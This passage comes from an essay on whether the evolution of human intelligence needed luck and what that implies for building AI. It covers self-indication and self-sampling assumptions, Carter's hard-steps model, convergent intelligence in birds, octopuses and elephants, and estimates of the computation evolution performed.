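SIA favors the alternative to Hard Intelligence by a factor of 10<sup>1000</sup> in Shulman and Bostrom's two scenarios, and almost no evidence could outweigh that. They calculate that even if everything else we knew made Hard Intelligence a trillion trillion times as probable as the alternative, a believer in SIA should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that Hard Intelligence was false.

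The SSA result depends on the universe having plenty of planets. If only a thousand planets had life, the chance that any civilisation existed would be about one in a thousand on the hard hypothesis, and almost certain on the easy one. The existence of even one civilisation would then favour the easy hypothesis by about a thousand to one, even without SIA. So Hard Intelligence requires a universe with something like 10<sup>1000</sup> planets, far more than astronomers can see. It remains possible, though, because on some cosmological theories the universe is infinite.

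### Who belongs in the reference class

SSA's answer also depends on the reference class. If the class in God's Coin Toss includes only people who have discovered that they are in the first ten rooms, the discovery is not evidence about how the coin landed, because everyone in the class has made it whether the coin landed heads or tails.

In the planetary case, a wider reference class has the opposite effect. Suppose the class includes every animal on every planet with life, and that the animals far outnumber the members of civilisations. Only a small fraction of the class then belongs to a civilisation, and that fraction is nearly 100,000 times smaller if the hard hypothesis is true. SSA now gives almost the same answer as SIA. Whether our existence shows that intelligence evolves easily therefore depends on whether a person should reason as if she could have been another kind of animal,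 which biology can't settle.

SIA avoids this problem as long as the reference class includes everyone who can't tell their situation from ours. Shulman and Bostrom explain that widening the class adds observers, which makes a hypothesis more likely, but also makes our own observations a smaller share of the total, which makes it less likely by the same factor.

Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, proposed an alternative called Full Indexical Conditioning. An imaginary reasoner, Alice, uses everything she knows about herself as evidence. She multiplies the probability that someone with exactly her memories exists by the probability that, out of all the observers there are, she would be the one selected. Let *M* be the number of planets with life, *p* the share of them that produce a civilisation, *k* the number of people in each civilisation,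 and ε the tiny chance that any given person has exactly Alice's memories. With all members of civilisations as the reference class, their formula gives:

(*Mpk*ε) × 1/(*Mpk*) = ε

The share *p* cancels out, so Alice's existence favours neither hypothesis. An earlier proposal by the statistician Radford Neal uses only the first factor. Because that factor grows with *p*, his method favours crowded universes, much as SIA does. Brewer and colleagues added the second factor to avoid this.

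They also argue that the choice of reference class doesn't affect substantive conclusions as long as the class is large enough for the question. But if the class also includes *a* animals on each planet, the second factor becomes 1/(*M*(*a* + *pk*)), *p* no longer cancels, and Alice's existence again favours the view that intelligence evolves easily. So the disagreement about who belongs in the class is now about how large the class must be.

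### Objections to SIA

The best-known objection to SIA is Bostrom's story of the Presumptuous Philosopher. Physicists have narrowed their options to two theories, one implying that the universe contains a trillion trillion observers and the other a trillion trillion trillion. They are preparing a simple experiment to decide between the theories when a philosopher tells them not to bother, because the second is about a trillion times more likely. Someone who uses SIA to prove that intelligence evolves easily is applying the same reasoning to biology. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that drawing such strong conclusions from almost no evidence may seem objectionable, and Shulman writes in his slides that SIA requires "much counterintuitive bullet-biting".

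Adelstein (2024), in *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, defends the philosopher's reasoning. He argues that a universe with more people was more likely to contain any particular person, so that person's existence is ordinary evidence for such a universe. He also uses another of Bostrom's stories to argue that every alternative has worse implications.

In one thought experiment, Adam and Eve are the first two people, and they know that if they have a child they will have billions of descendants. They resolve to have a child unless a wounded deer passes their cave. If they do have the child, they will have been the first two of billions of people, which is an extremely unlikely position for anyone drawn at random from the whole of humanity. Under SSA, Adam should therefore be nearly certain that the deer will come. Under SIA, the billions of descendants make the populous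 future more likely by the same factor that Adam's early position makes it less likely, so he has no special reason to expect a deer. Bostrom accepts the SSA conclusion, though he denies that Adam's plan would cause the deer to come. Adelstein finds the conclusion absurd.

SIA does allow people to be confident about unlikely events in the past. Suppose the universe would have become far more populous only if the players in a poker game a century ago drew a long run of royal flushes. A believer in SIA should then think they probably did. Adelstein considers this acceptable because people often infer unlikely past events from present evidence. He adds that SSA can be just as presumptuous. If archaeologists found strong evidence that quadrillions of prehistoric people had lived, a believer in SSA would have to conclude that the archaeologists were probably wrong, since it would be very surprising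 to be born so late.

I find the deer hard to accept too, but that doesn't justify odds of 100,000 to 1 about evolution.

Adelstein says that nobody should be certain of SIA, given how much philosophers disagree, and that people should therefore take empirical evidence seriously. Someone who is equally confident in SIA and SSA, and averages the probabilities they give in the planetary case, ends up about 75% confident that intelligence evolves easily. In 2026 the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz agreed with Isaacs, Hawthorne and Russell that "all the precise theories we know of face very serious objections".

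SIA also has trouble with infinity. If you give even a tiny probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us, applying SIA makes you certain of it. When Shulman and Bostrom first circulated their paper online, one reader replied that this was not a flaw in SIA and that people should stop messing about with infinity. Adelstein accepts the conclusion and even argues that SIA gives strong reason to think that every possible person exists. He points out that some existing views already imply this, such as David Lewis's theory that every possible world is real.

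That defence weakens the evolutionary argument. If infinitely many planets have life, there are infinitely many civilisations whether intelligence arises on one planet in ten or one in a million, so the number of observers no longer favours either hypothesis. Recovering the factor of 100,000 requires the further assumption that we should compare something like the number of observers per planet.

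Simulations cause a different problem. Bostrom has argued that advanced civilisations might run computer simulations of conscious people, who could greatly outnumber people outside simulations. Under SIA, even a small initial suspicion that we are simulated grows into extreme confidence, because there could be so many simulated observers with our experiences. The number of these observers then depends mainly on how much of the universe's computing resources civilisations take over. Once civilisations are common enough to claim most of those resources, additional civilisations add hardly any observers.

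Shulman and Bostrom conclude that SIA still rules out Hard Intelligence, but allows intelligence to be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system. SIA may not favour intelligence evolving on one planet in ten over one in a million, since a million civilisations among a trillion planets might be enough to claim the resources. They add that SIA would also directly support the feasibility of AI, because advanced AI would make it easier to create huge simulated populations.

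### Our late arrival and the empty sky

SIA favours worlds with many observers in our situation, which includes living on a planet that took about 4.5 billion years to produce us. If intelligence usually appeared quickly, there would be more civilisations but fewer late ones like ours. So even without infinities or simulations, SIA doesn't favour the worlds where intelligence evolves most easily.

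Suppose, as a simple model, that intelligence is equally likely to appear on a planet in any million years. The number of planets where it first appears at about 4.5 billion years is then highest if the average wait is also 4.5 billion years. If the average wait is ten times shorter, there are only about 1/800 as many such planets, because nearly every planet has produced a civilisation long before. If it is ten times longer, there are still about a quarter as many. Our late arrival is therefore strong evidence against intelligence evolving very easily and, under SIA, favours an intermediate difficulty.

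We also see no aliens. If intelligent life were common, some of it might have colonised the Earth before humans evolved, or at least made itself visible. The economist Robin Hanson calls whatever prevents this the Great Filter. It could come early, for instance if intelligence hardly ever evolves, or late, if civilisations destroy themselves or can't travel between the stars.

SIA favours a late filter, which leaves room for many civilisations at our stage. Shulman and Bostrom note that someone who starts with only 0.1% confidence in such an explanation will, after applying SIA, find it more likely than intelligence being extremely rare. This reconciles easy evolution with the empty sky, but Katja Grace has argued that it also counts against some kinds of AI. An AI powerful enough to cross interstellar space would be good at getting past a late filter, so under SIA the empty sky is a reason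 to doubt that anyone can build one.

Adelstein answers Grace partly by saying that SIA favours an infinite universe, which contains the same number of people whether the filter is early or late. But by the same reasoning, an infinite universe contains the same number of people whether or not intelligence evolves easily. A defender of the evolutionary argument who uses this reply to Grace therefore can't also claim that SIA supports the view that intelligence evolves easily.

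A late filter would also have to be extremely reliable. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) models technology, such as self-copying probes, that spreads through the universe at a tenth of the speed of light. In the model, if even one star in 10<sup>16</sup> had launched such technology, it would have filled over 99.9% of the universe by now. So if one star in a million had produced a civilisation, it would have been enough for one in ten billion of those civilisations to launch it. The model assumes that the technology never stops spreading and that the regions it reaches no longer produce observers like us. If those assumptions are roughly right, civilisations can be common only if almost all of them fail or choose not to launch it.

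### What luck does to estimates of computation

If evolution needed luck, the amount of computation it performed on Earth may be a poor guide to how much engineers need. Some forecasters use an evolution anchor, which estimates the computation needed to train human-level AI from the computation nervous systems performed over evolutionary history. They measure it in FLOP (arithmetic operations) and often treat the total as an upper limit.

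In *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, Ege Erdil put that limit at around 10<sup>45</sup> FLOP and then questioned it. He argued that if evolution produces intelligence on only a few planets, the limit should be divided by the probability that one planet's worth of evolution is enough. If it succeeds on one planet in ten, the limit rises to 10<sup>46</sup> FLOP, a small change for so rough an estimate. If it succeeds on one in a million, the limit rises to 10<sup>51</sup>, and under Hard Intelligence it rises to 10<sup>1045</sup>. Observation selection makes it difficult to say anything about this probability, so the limit might be useless.

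A commenter objected that this overstates how much searching is needed, because running one search for longer is much more efficient than running many separate searches and keeping the luckiest. How much more efficient depends on the number of hard steps, which are evolutionary changes whose expected waiting time is longer than the period for which a planet stays habitable. Shulman and Bostrom use a model in which the chance of completing *n* hard steps in a time *t* is proportional to *t*<sup>n</sup>. Suppose a planet has one chance in a trillion of producing intelligence. If that is because of a single hard step, one search would have to run about a trillion times longer to have a good chance. If there were four hard steps, it would have to run only about a thousand times longer, since 1,000<sup>4</sup> is a trillion.

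Erdil agreed that the compute required would grow more slowly than the number of planets, but replied that in an infinite universe that number could be arbitrarily large, so the compute required would still have no limit. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a review of such criticisms, adds up to six orders of magnitude for observation selection, which raises its estimate from 10<sup>41</sup> to as much as 10<sup>47</sup> FLOP. Six orders of magnitude would fully correct for intelligence evolving on one planet in a million, but would be far too small a correction if Hard Intelligence were true.

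### Kosoy's lucky module

The worst case for engineers is that evolution needed all its luck for a single step that they also have to take. Vanessa Kosoy proposed a model of this kind in *Computation complexity of AGI design*, conjecturing that programs for general intelligence are so hard to find that designing one from scratch is computationally intractable. Evolution would then have had almost no chance of producing general intelligence on any given planet, but in an infinite universe it would still succeed somewhere, and we would find ourselves in one of those places.

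Human intelligence seems to have grown quickly after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, which doesn't look like a long wait for one improbable event. To explain this, Kosoy divides intelligence into an easy module, E, which natural selection can improve in the ordinary way, and a hard module, H, which contains most of the complexity.

1. At first, an early version of E evolves together with a crude substitute for H, which works for many cases in a narrow domain.
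2. H then appears through sheer luck and replaces the substitute.
3. Natural selection quickly adapts E to make use of H.

The fast growth is the third stage, so engineers could learn nothing from it about how hard H was to find. On this model, they would have to copy H from the human brain and could design only E themselves.

Kosoy's case for the conjecture rests on analogies with hard problems in computer science, and she conceded that she was "handwaving". She also acknowledged that designing intelligence might be exponentially hard in general but still feasible at the human level. After a reader pointed her to Shulman and Bostrom's paper, she called her own treatment of observation selection "unforgivably oversimplified", though she didn't like their reliance on the self-sampling assumption (SSA) and the self-indication assumption (SIA) either.

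One commenter argued that the model put the difficulty in the wrong place. Computers could already beat people at chess and scheduling, which chimpanzees can't do at all, but struggled with vision and movement, which chimpanzees manage easily. This suggested that the long evolution from worm to chimpanzee was harder than the short one from chimpanzee to human. Kosoy replied that the programs succeeded only at narrow tasks and failed at those that need creativity, such as proving mathematical theorems. That reply is weaker now that AI proves new theorems, including the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis that Lance Fortnow described in October 2026. A defender of the model could still say that such systems learn from the writings of people who already have H.

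Another commenter pointed out that, however much luck evolution needed, every healthy child now grows an intelligent brain from a few tens of thousands of genes, so the process is repeatable and people can study it. This supports the claim that minds can be built and fits Kosoy's advice to copy the brain, but it doesn't show that engineers could have found H without a brain to copy.

Other readers brought up dolphins, octopuses and clever birds. If H is what makes an animal intelligent at all, then H or something like it would have had to evolve several times on one planet, which we wouldn't expect of an almost impossible accident. Kosoy could place H only in the gap between those animals and humans, or in an ancestor they all share.

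## What other intelligent animals and the timing of evolution show

Dolphins, octopuses and clever birds are useful evidence because humans could have existed without them, just as they could have existed without echolocation. People were bound to find human intelligence on their own planet, but every other animal there could easily have been unintelligent.

In convergent evolution, separate lineages independently evolve the same ability. Image-forming eyes, the standard example, evolved perhaps forty times, and the biologist Ernst Mayr concluded that evolving them is "not at all improbable". If clever animals also evolved several times, that supports premise 2′, the claim that evolution didn't need extraordinary luck to produce us. This evidence matters most to people who reason by the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), because the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) favours easy evolution almost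 regardless of what biologists find.

### Octopuses, crows and elephants

Humans and octopuses last shared an ancestor at least 560 million years ago. Shulman and Bostrom describe this ancestor, from which earthworms also descend, as a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses now have more nervous tissue for their body size than fish or reptiles do, and they use tools and signal to one another visually. In 1992 Graziano Fiorito and Pietro Scotto tested whether octopuses can learn by watching. They trained some to attack either a red ball or a white one, while untrained octopuses in the next tank later watched them do it. The researchers then offered the observers both balls and rewarded neither choice. The observers mostly attacked the colour they had seen attacked.

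The common ancestor of humans and crows lived about 300 million years ago. In 2002, Alex Weir and his colleagues reported that a captive New Caledonian crow named Betty had, without training, bent a straight piece of wire into a hook and used it to pull a small bucket of food out of a vertical tube. When they then gave her only straight wire, she made a working hook in nine of ten trials. Christian Rutz and colleagues later found that wild-caught crows of the same species also bend sticks when they make tools. Betty may therefore have been adapting a habit of her species rather than working out something new, but the species still evolved that habit independently of humans.

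Elephants are closer relatives of ours, and our last common ancestor lived about 100 million years ago. In 2011 Joshua Plotnik and colleagues gave pairs of Asian elephants a tray of food that they could reach only by pulling both ends of a rope at the same time. If one elephant pulled alone, the rope slid out and the tray didn't move. The elephants learned to wait up to 45 seconds for a late partner. One found that she could stand on her end of the rope and let her partner pull. A review that Shulman and Bostrom cite rates elephants as comparable to non-human great apes, based on their tool use, number sense, empathy and ability to recognise themselves in a mirror.

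Flexible learning and tool use evolved from simple nervous systems several times, so that step probably didn't take extraordinary luck. Without the evidence from these animals, we might have suspected that it was the great obstacle to human intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the probability that intelligence is hard to evolve is the sum of the probabilities of all the particular ways it could be hard, so ruling one out should reduce the total.

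The existence of other intelligent animals may not greatly reduce the chance that intelligence is hard to evolve. Suppose someone is 60% confident that intelligence evolves easily, and divides the other 40% equally among four stages, any one of which might have needed extraordinary luck. If these animals show conclusively that one stage didn't need such luck, the chance that intelligence is hard to evolve drops from 40% to 33%. It would drop further for someone who had considered that stage the most likely obstacle.

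### Bird brains and mammal brains

Convergence is more informative if the animals evolved their abilities with different brains. Birds are the best test of this. AI Impacts' *Investigation into the relationship between neuron count and intelligence* (2019), by a group that researches the future of AI, notes that birds are the only animals other than primates whose brains have reached a similar number of neurons. Most of a mammal's cerebral cortex has six layers, with its neurons arranged in vertical columns. In the corresponding part of a bird's brain, the pallium, neurons form clusters rather than layers and columns. Birds' neurons are also smaller and more tightly packed, probably because a heavy head makes flying harder.

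Biologists have long disagreed about whether the two structures are versions of the same inherited one. In February 2025 *Science* published several studies that compared them cell by cell. In one, *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues (2025) studied chickens, geckos and mice. They determined when each group of neurons forms in the embryo, which genes are active in individual cells, and where in the brain those cells sit. In all three animals, circuits carry information from the senses through a similar series of stations. But the neurons at matching stations form at different times and in different regions of the developing brain, which suggests that birds and mammals evolved these circuits separately.

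Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues (2025), in *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, made an atlas of the cell types in the chicken's pallium and compared it with atlases for mice and reptiles. Chickens share most types of inhibitory neurons (which quieten other neurons) with mice and reptiles, but their excitatory neurons (which make other neurons more active) have diverged in many regions. Two parts of the chicken's pallium that begin in different places have similar patterns of gene activity by late development.

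Birds and mammals therefore seem to have evolved different brains from partly shared components. This is good evidence that more than one brain layout can support intelligence, but much weaker evidence that the components were easy to evolve, since both groups inherited many of them from a common ancestor.

AI Impacts tried to find out whether one of the two layouts works better. Its researchers picked two primates and two parrots with similar neuron counts. The squirrel monkey has 3.2 billion neurons and the blue-and-yellow macaw 3.1 billion, while the owl monkey has 1.5 billion and the grey parrot 1.6 billion. The researchers collected reports of how these animals and their close relatives behave in the wild, removed where possible any details that would identify an animal as a bird or a primate, and asked 83 people to judge which behaviour was more intelligent. Neither group's smaller-brained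 animal beat both animals of the other group, which would have suggested that its layout was superior. The raters put the two larger-brained animals ahead overall, mainly because those animals use tools, and favoured neither birds nor primates.

This was a small survey of people's impressions. AI Impacts defends the method by citing studies of how well people judge one another. In one, strangers watched a short video of someone reading from a script, and their ratings of that person's intelligence correlated at 0.38 with test scores. Nobody knows whether people judge parrots as well, and there were too few laboratory tests of these species to check. Still, if primates had a much better design, one might have expected some sign of it in the ratings.

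### What the animals leave open

All these animals descend from something that already had neurons. According to Shulman and Bostrom, nervous systems evolved only once on Earth, so the intelligence of octopuses and crows can't rule out that this step was arbitrarily unlikely. The common ancestor, a worm, may also have had some obscure feature that made intelligence possible in its descendants, and that feature might have taken great luck to evolve. This would resemble the history of eyes, which evolved many times but all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and some of the same regulatory genes, inherited from a common ancestor.

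If the evolution of intelligence took luck, how much that matters to an engineer depends on the kind of luck. Luck with the Earth's climate or the layout of the Solar System would be irrelevant, because writing a program doesn't depend on either. Luck with neurons could matter more. Computer models of single neurons predict their behaviour well, but Shulman and Bostrom allow that the models might leave out something subtle that intelligence depends on.

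Another possibility is that an octopus's brain works in a way that can't extend to human level, much as a chess program's methods can't extend beyond chess. Crows and octopuses are far more general than a chess program, but nobody has watched either of them evolve any further. Shulman lists three explanations that fit the evidence:

- Human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily from a simple nervous system.
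- The brain of the common ancestor was unusually easy to extend, and observers can evolve only where that was so.
- Evolution needed great luck to get from crows, octopuses or monkeys to humans.

The last explanation is hard to exclude, because no species other than humans has reached human-level intelligence. If crows or elephants could easily evolve it, one might expect at least one of them to have done so.

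Shulman and Bostrom reply that the first such species may prevent any others. Humans have become the dominant tool-users and driven a great many species to extinction, though researchers still debate whether the Neanderthals were among them. If this is what usually happens, most civilisations will be the first and only ones on their planets, even if intelligence evolves easily. Our being alone is therefore poor evidence that the last stage is hard. It is not evidence that the stage is easy either, and the reply does not show that the descendants of other intelligent animals, such as crows, would ever have developed technology like radio.

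### Carter's coincidence

The timing of evolution provides a different kind of evidence. The physicist Brandon Carter (1983), in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, noticed that humans appeared when the Earth was about 5 billion years old, and that the Sun would burn steadily for a total of about 10 billion years. These times differ only by a factor of two, although there is no obvious connection between the biology that determines how long evolution takes and the physics that determines how long a star burns.

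He compared three possibilities for how long intelligence takes to evolve on average, if conditions stay suitable indefinitely.

1. **Much less than the life of the Sun.** We should then have appeared much earlier, and Carter could think of no reason for a long delay.
2. **About the same as the life of the Sun.** This would be a coincidence, because the average could have been anything from thousands of years to trillions.
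3. **Much more than the life of the Sun.** Most planets would then never produce observers. The few that did would have to do it before their star gave out, and would probably use up a good part of the available time.

Carter chose the third. He concluded that at least one step in human evolution, but probably not more than two, was highly unlikely to occur in the time available. Later writers call these hard steps.

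Carter assumes that we have no idea how long intelligence ought to take to evolve, so he gives the middle possibility a low probability. A biologist with good independent reasons to expect it to take a few billion years wouldn't have to agree.

### Picking locks against the clock

Carter's conclusion that there were only one or two hard steps rests on a fact about lucky successes, which Robin Hanson explains with an example quoted by Shulman and Bostrom. A burglar has to open five locks by trial and error, and the locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. If the burglar had unlimited time, we could tell fairly well which lock was which from how long each one took.

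Suppose everyone who tries has only one hour for all five locks, and we hear only about those who succeed. In one of Hanson's successful runs, the times were about 0.005, 0.09, 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. The two easy locks are still recognisable, but the other three took about the same time, though one normally takes a hundred times as long as another. Even if the worst lock took a million years on average, it would open in about 0.2 or 0.3 hours in the successful runs, because anyone who spent longer on it ran out of time.

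The hard steps on a successful planet should therefore be spread fairly evenly over its habitable period, however much they differ in difficulty. Their dates are like the positions of *n* darts that land at random on a timeline of length *T*. The last step comes before some time *t* only if every dart lands before *t*, and the chance of that is:

P(finished by *t*, given success within *T*) = (*t*/*T*)<sup>n</sup>

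Carter's numbers put us about halfway through the window, so the formula gives 50% for one hard step, 25% for two and 12.5% for three, which is why he stopped at two. Later research shortened the estimated window, because the Sun is slowly getting brighter and will probably make the Earth uninhabitable in somewhat more than a billion years. With 4.4 of 5.5 billion years used, *t*/*T* is 0.8. Seven hard steps then have a 21% chance of finishing as early as ours did, which agrees with Hanson's calculation. The chance is about 1% for twenty steps and about two in ten billion for a hundred.

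So if the model is right, our evolution can't have depended on hundreds of lucky breaks that we overlook because of observation selection. Between the few hard steps, life must have progressed roughly as far as natural selection would take it on an ordinary planet.

However, the formula limits only the number of hard steps. A single step with one chance in 10<sup>1000</sup> would produce the same timing as one with a chance of one in ten. The dates therefore can't rule out Shulman and Bostrom's Hard Intelligence scenario, as long as almost all the improbability comes from a handful of steps.

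### The last six million years

Shulman and Bostrom conclude, more specifically, that at most one hard step is likely to have happened in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, because hard steps are usually hundreds of millions of years apart. If there were seven hard steps and the last was something peculiar to humans, the other six could have fallen anywhere in the preceding 4.4 billion years. The chance that at least one of those six fell in the final 6 million years is about 0.8%.

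This is useful to engineers who think that early steps such as multicellular life are irrelevant to AI, because it allows at most one extraordinarily lucky event in the part of evolution that made us different from other apes, though it doesn't rule that one out. Vanessa Kosoy's lucky module, which appeared by accident and which selection quickly put to use, would count as one hard step and fits the dates.

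The inference also assumes that a hard step is permanent once it has happened, but an asteroid might wipe out the only animals that had taken it. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, extended Carter's model to include catastrophes that undo earlier progress, and found that hard steps can then come quickly or in clusters. If disasters keep resetting a lineage, intelligence evolves mostly on planets where the next step happened before the next disaster. Shulman and Bostrom had considered the same objection. They agreed that ignoring such catastrophes would make Carter's model underestimate the number of hard steps, but thought the error small at plausible rates of catastrophe, because a longer period also gives the steps more opportunities to happen.

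They mention another gap in the model. Early nervous systems might come in several designs, of which only a few can lead to human-level intelligence, and whichever appears first might crowd out the rest. Evolution would then get stuck on most planets, but the lucky ones would reach intelligence on an ordinary schedule, so no one could tell from the timing that they had been lucky. Engineers could get stuck in the same way, though they can abandon a bad design more easily than evolution can.

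### A planet that took its time

Carter rejected the view that intelligence usually evolves quickly because he could think of no reason for its long delay on Earth. Mills, Macalady and colleagues reply in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024; final version in *Science Advances*, 2025) that geologists can easily think of one, which is that the Earth was unfit for human beings for most of its history.

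Mills and colleagues propose that each major change happened fairly soon after the environment allowed it, and that there may have been no hard steps at all. Their main example is oxygen. The air contained no more than traces of it until 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago, and oxygen settled near its present level only about 400 million years ago. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, people need at least 53 to 59% of today's oxygen to live somewhere long term. On these figures, humans could have lived on Earth for only the last 9% or so of its history. An open fire needs even more oxygen, about 88% of the present level, so a species that evolved in thinner air might never have smelted metal. Complex cells and animals need less oxygen than we do, but they too could evolve only after some was available.

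They also have to explain why the usual candidates for hard steps each seem to have happened only once. They list five: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. They suggest that some of these may have happened several times, but all but one lineage died out and left no trace. In other cases, the first success may have prevented later ones by using up resources or changing the planet.

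One example is an amoeba called *Paulinella*, which gained photosynthesis by capturing a bacterium 90 to 140 million years ago. Biologists had long believed that complex cells had only once turned a captured bacterium into a permanent organ for photosynthesis, more than a billion years ago. That earlier event involved a different bacterium and led to all the algae and land plants in the main photosynthetic lineage, including over 500,000 species of land plant. Biologists know of only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella*. If it had lived and died out a billion years earlier, nobody would know about it.

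Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. Their oxygen explanation can't cover the origin of life or of photosynthesis, which both happened before there was any oxygen, so they suggest other conditions for those steps, such as cooler seas or more land. Nobody is sure how much oxygen the first animals needed. The rise of oxygen might itself have been lucky, in which case the Earth would have passed geological hard steps instead of biological ones. That would be good news for an engineer, since the difficulty would lie in the chemistry of the air.

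Hanson answered Mills and colleagues in *Life Without Hard Steps?*, a post he updated when the final version of their paper came out. He accepts that any particular change might have been waiting for the right environment. But he thinks they fail to explain why the big changes are spaced fairly evenly, with a typical gap about as long as the time the Earth has left. Their own figures are an average gap of 0.84 billion years and about a billion years remaining. Carter's model predicts this pattern, but Hanson thinks that under theirs it could only be a remarkable coincidence. He adds that if intelligence evolves readily, something else has to explain why we see no alien civilisations, and that Mills and colleagues don't explore what that might be.

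The spacing is weaker evidence than it seems, because there are only five events, the dates of several are uncertain by hundreds of millions of years, and people chose the candidates partly because they are well spread out. Hanson's argument from the empty sky seems stronger to me, though it concerns everything that might stop a civilisation from spreading, not only the evolution of minds.

### Combining delays with hard steps

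Nobody has to choose between slow geology and bad odds. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, added the delays to Carter's model. After photosynthesis began to release oxygen, the gas took about half a billion years to build up in the air. After complex cells appeared, another billion years or more went by before their descendants had changed the planet enough for large animals. During these periods the next hard step could not happen. If the delays add up to Δ, the expected date of the last of *n* steps is:

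(*nT* + Δ) / (*n* + 1)

Watson takes the window as 5.7 billion years and puts humans 80% of the way through it. The best fit is four hard steps if there are no delays, and between two and three if there are 1.5 billion years of delays. He suggests photosynthesis and complex cells as the two early steps, and counts the combination of traits that separates us from other animals as the last.

Watson includes humans because he sees no fundamental obstacle to a technological species having appeared at any time in the last 500 million years. A lack of oxygen does not explain that wait, or at least not its last 400 million years. But 400 million years is too short to show that the step was hard. If intelligence took 500 million years on average to evolve once there were animals and enough oxygen, it would appear within 400 million years slightly more than half the time. It would also usually appear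 before the Earth became uninhabitable, so it would not be a hard step.

Watson agrees with Mills and colleagues that astronomers could test whether photosynthesis was a hard step by looking for oxygen in the atmospheres of planets around other stars, which telescopes will soon be able to examine. If oxygen-rich atmospheres are common on planets like ours, the step was probably not hard. Watson expects that astronomers will almost certainly not find any. Some lifeless processes also produce oxygen, so he recommends looking for methane alongside it. The results won't help engineers much, because even finding many such planets would show only that photosynthesis evolves easily. The difficulty of getting from a clever animal to a human being would remain as uncertain as before.

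### Luck in human prehistory

Several writers have suggested that that last stage depended on a lucky accident. Carter suggested two hard steps, the origin of the genetic code and "the final breakthrough in cerebral development". *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) similarly pairs the genetic code with symbolic language.

According to the neurogeneticist Kenneth Kosik in Nautilus' *We Got Lucky as a Species* (2026), our ancestors nearly died out about 900,000 years ago, as the ice ages became more severe and droughts spread through Africa. As many as 99% of them disappeared, and the population had only about 1,280 breeding members for some 117,000 years. Populations generally need between 500 and 5,000 to survive, so the human line could easily have ended there.

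The numbers come from a 2023 study that inferred them from the genomes of living people, and hardly any African fossils from the period exist to check them against. Yun Deng, Rasmus Nielsen and Yun Song have since argued that the population crash is probably an artefact of the statistical method. Even if the crash did happen, it shows that our ancestors were lucky to survive, not that they needed luck to become intelligent. By Kosik's own account, early human brains had already grown from about 600 to about 1,000 cubic centimetres before the crash, and *Homo erectus* had spread across much of Asia. If the African population had died out, a large-brained relative would still have survived elsewhere.

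The luck involved may also have been modest. If only one population in a hundred would have survived such a crisis, planets with civilisations would be a hundred times rarer, which is a small factor compared with the odds in Hard Intelligence. Engineers designing a mind wouldn't need this luck, because their work doesn't depend on a population surviving a drought.

Chance would matter more if the small population had affected which designs evolution could reach. In a very small group, a slightly harmful genetic variant can spread by accident. This sometimes lets evolution reach a better design when every path to it first leads through worse ones. If human intelligence was such a design, small improvements alone might never have produced it. To show that this happened, someone would have to identify changes to the brain that spread during those years and that natural selection would have removed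 in a larger population.

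## How much searching evolution did

Even if evolution needed no great luck, so that repeating its search on a similar scale would probably produce intelligence again, engineers would still need enough computing power to repeat it. Premise 3″ of the evolutionary argument is that computers will soon be fast enough. Whether that is true depends on how much searching evolution did.

Evolution had no foresight, yet it found minds after trying almost none of the possible genomes. Shulman and Bostrom cite a very rough estimate by Eric Baum that between 10<sup>30</sup> and 10<sup>40</sup> creatures have lived on Earth. The human genome has about three billion letters with four options for each, so the number of possible genomes of that length is a 1 followed by about 1.8 billion zeros. Baum concluded that evolution can't have relied on brute force. Good designs must often have been within reach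 of slightly worse ones, so that selection could move from one to the next.

### Counting neurons

Testing the candidates is usually the part of an evolutionary search that takes the most computation. To test a candidate mind, a computer has to simulate it as it develops, learns and acts. Shulman and Bostrom therefore counted the neurons that a computer would have to simulate, rather than counting animals. They started their count with the first nervous systems, less than a billion years ago, because engineers with electric power don't need to reinvent the chemistry of cells.

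Most of the neurons in Shulman and Bostrom's count belong to insects, of which about 10<sup>19</sup> are alive at any time. A honeybee has just under a million neurons, a fruit fly has 100,000, and many smaller insects may have only a few thousand. Shulman and Bostrom generously assumed that every insect has as many neurons as a fruit fly, which makes 10<sup>24</sup>, and multiplied by ten to cover all other animals. Humans hardly affect the total of 10<sup>25</sup>. Before farming, there were fewer than ten million people, and they had less than one ten-millionth of the world's neurons.

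The cost of simulating a neuron depends on how much detail intelligence requires, and nobody knows that. Shulman and Bostrom give a range of costs in FLOP/s, or arithmetic operations per second. To fit a billion years into a one-year run, the computer also has to work a billion times faster than life:

speed needed = 10<sup>25</sup> neurons × cost per neuron × 10<sup>9</sup>

A year has about 3 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, so multiplying the speed by that number gives the total.

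| How the computer models neurons | FLOP/s per neuron | Speed for a one-year run (FLOP/s) | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In groups, at the lowest cost | 1 | 10<sup>34</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>41</sup> |
| Singly, with a very simple model | 1,000 | 10<sup>37</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>44</sup> |
| Singly, with realistic electrical behaviour | 1.2 million | 10<sup>40</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>47</sup> |
| In many separate compartments, at the highest cost | 12 billion | 10<sup>44</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>51</sup> |

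Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10<sup>31</sup> to 10<sup>44</sup> FLOP/s. The upper figure is right, but the lower one looks like a slip, because their own inputs give 10<sup>34</sup>, a thousand times more. To get 10<sup>31</sup>, simulating a neuron would have to take a thousandth of an operation per second, and the least demanding model they mention takes about one.

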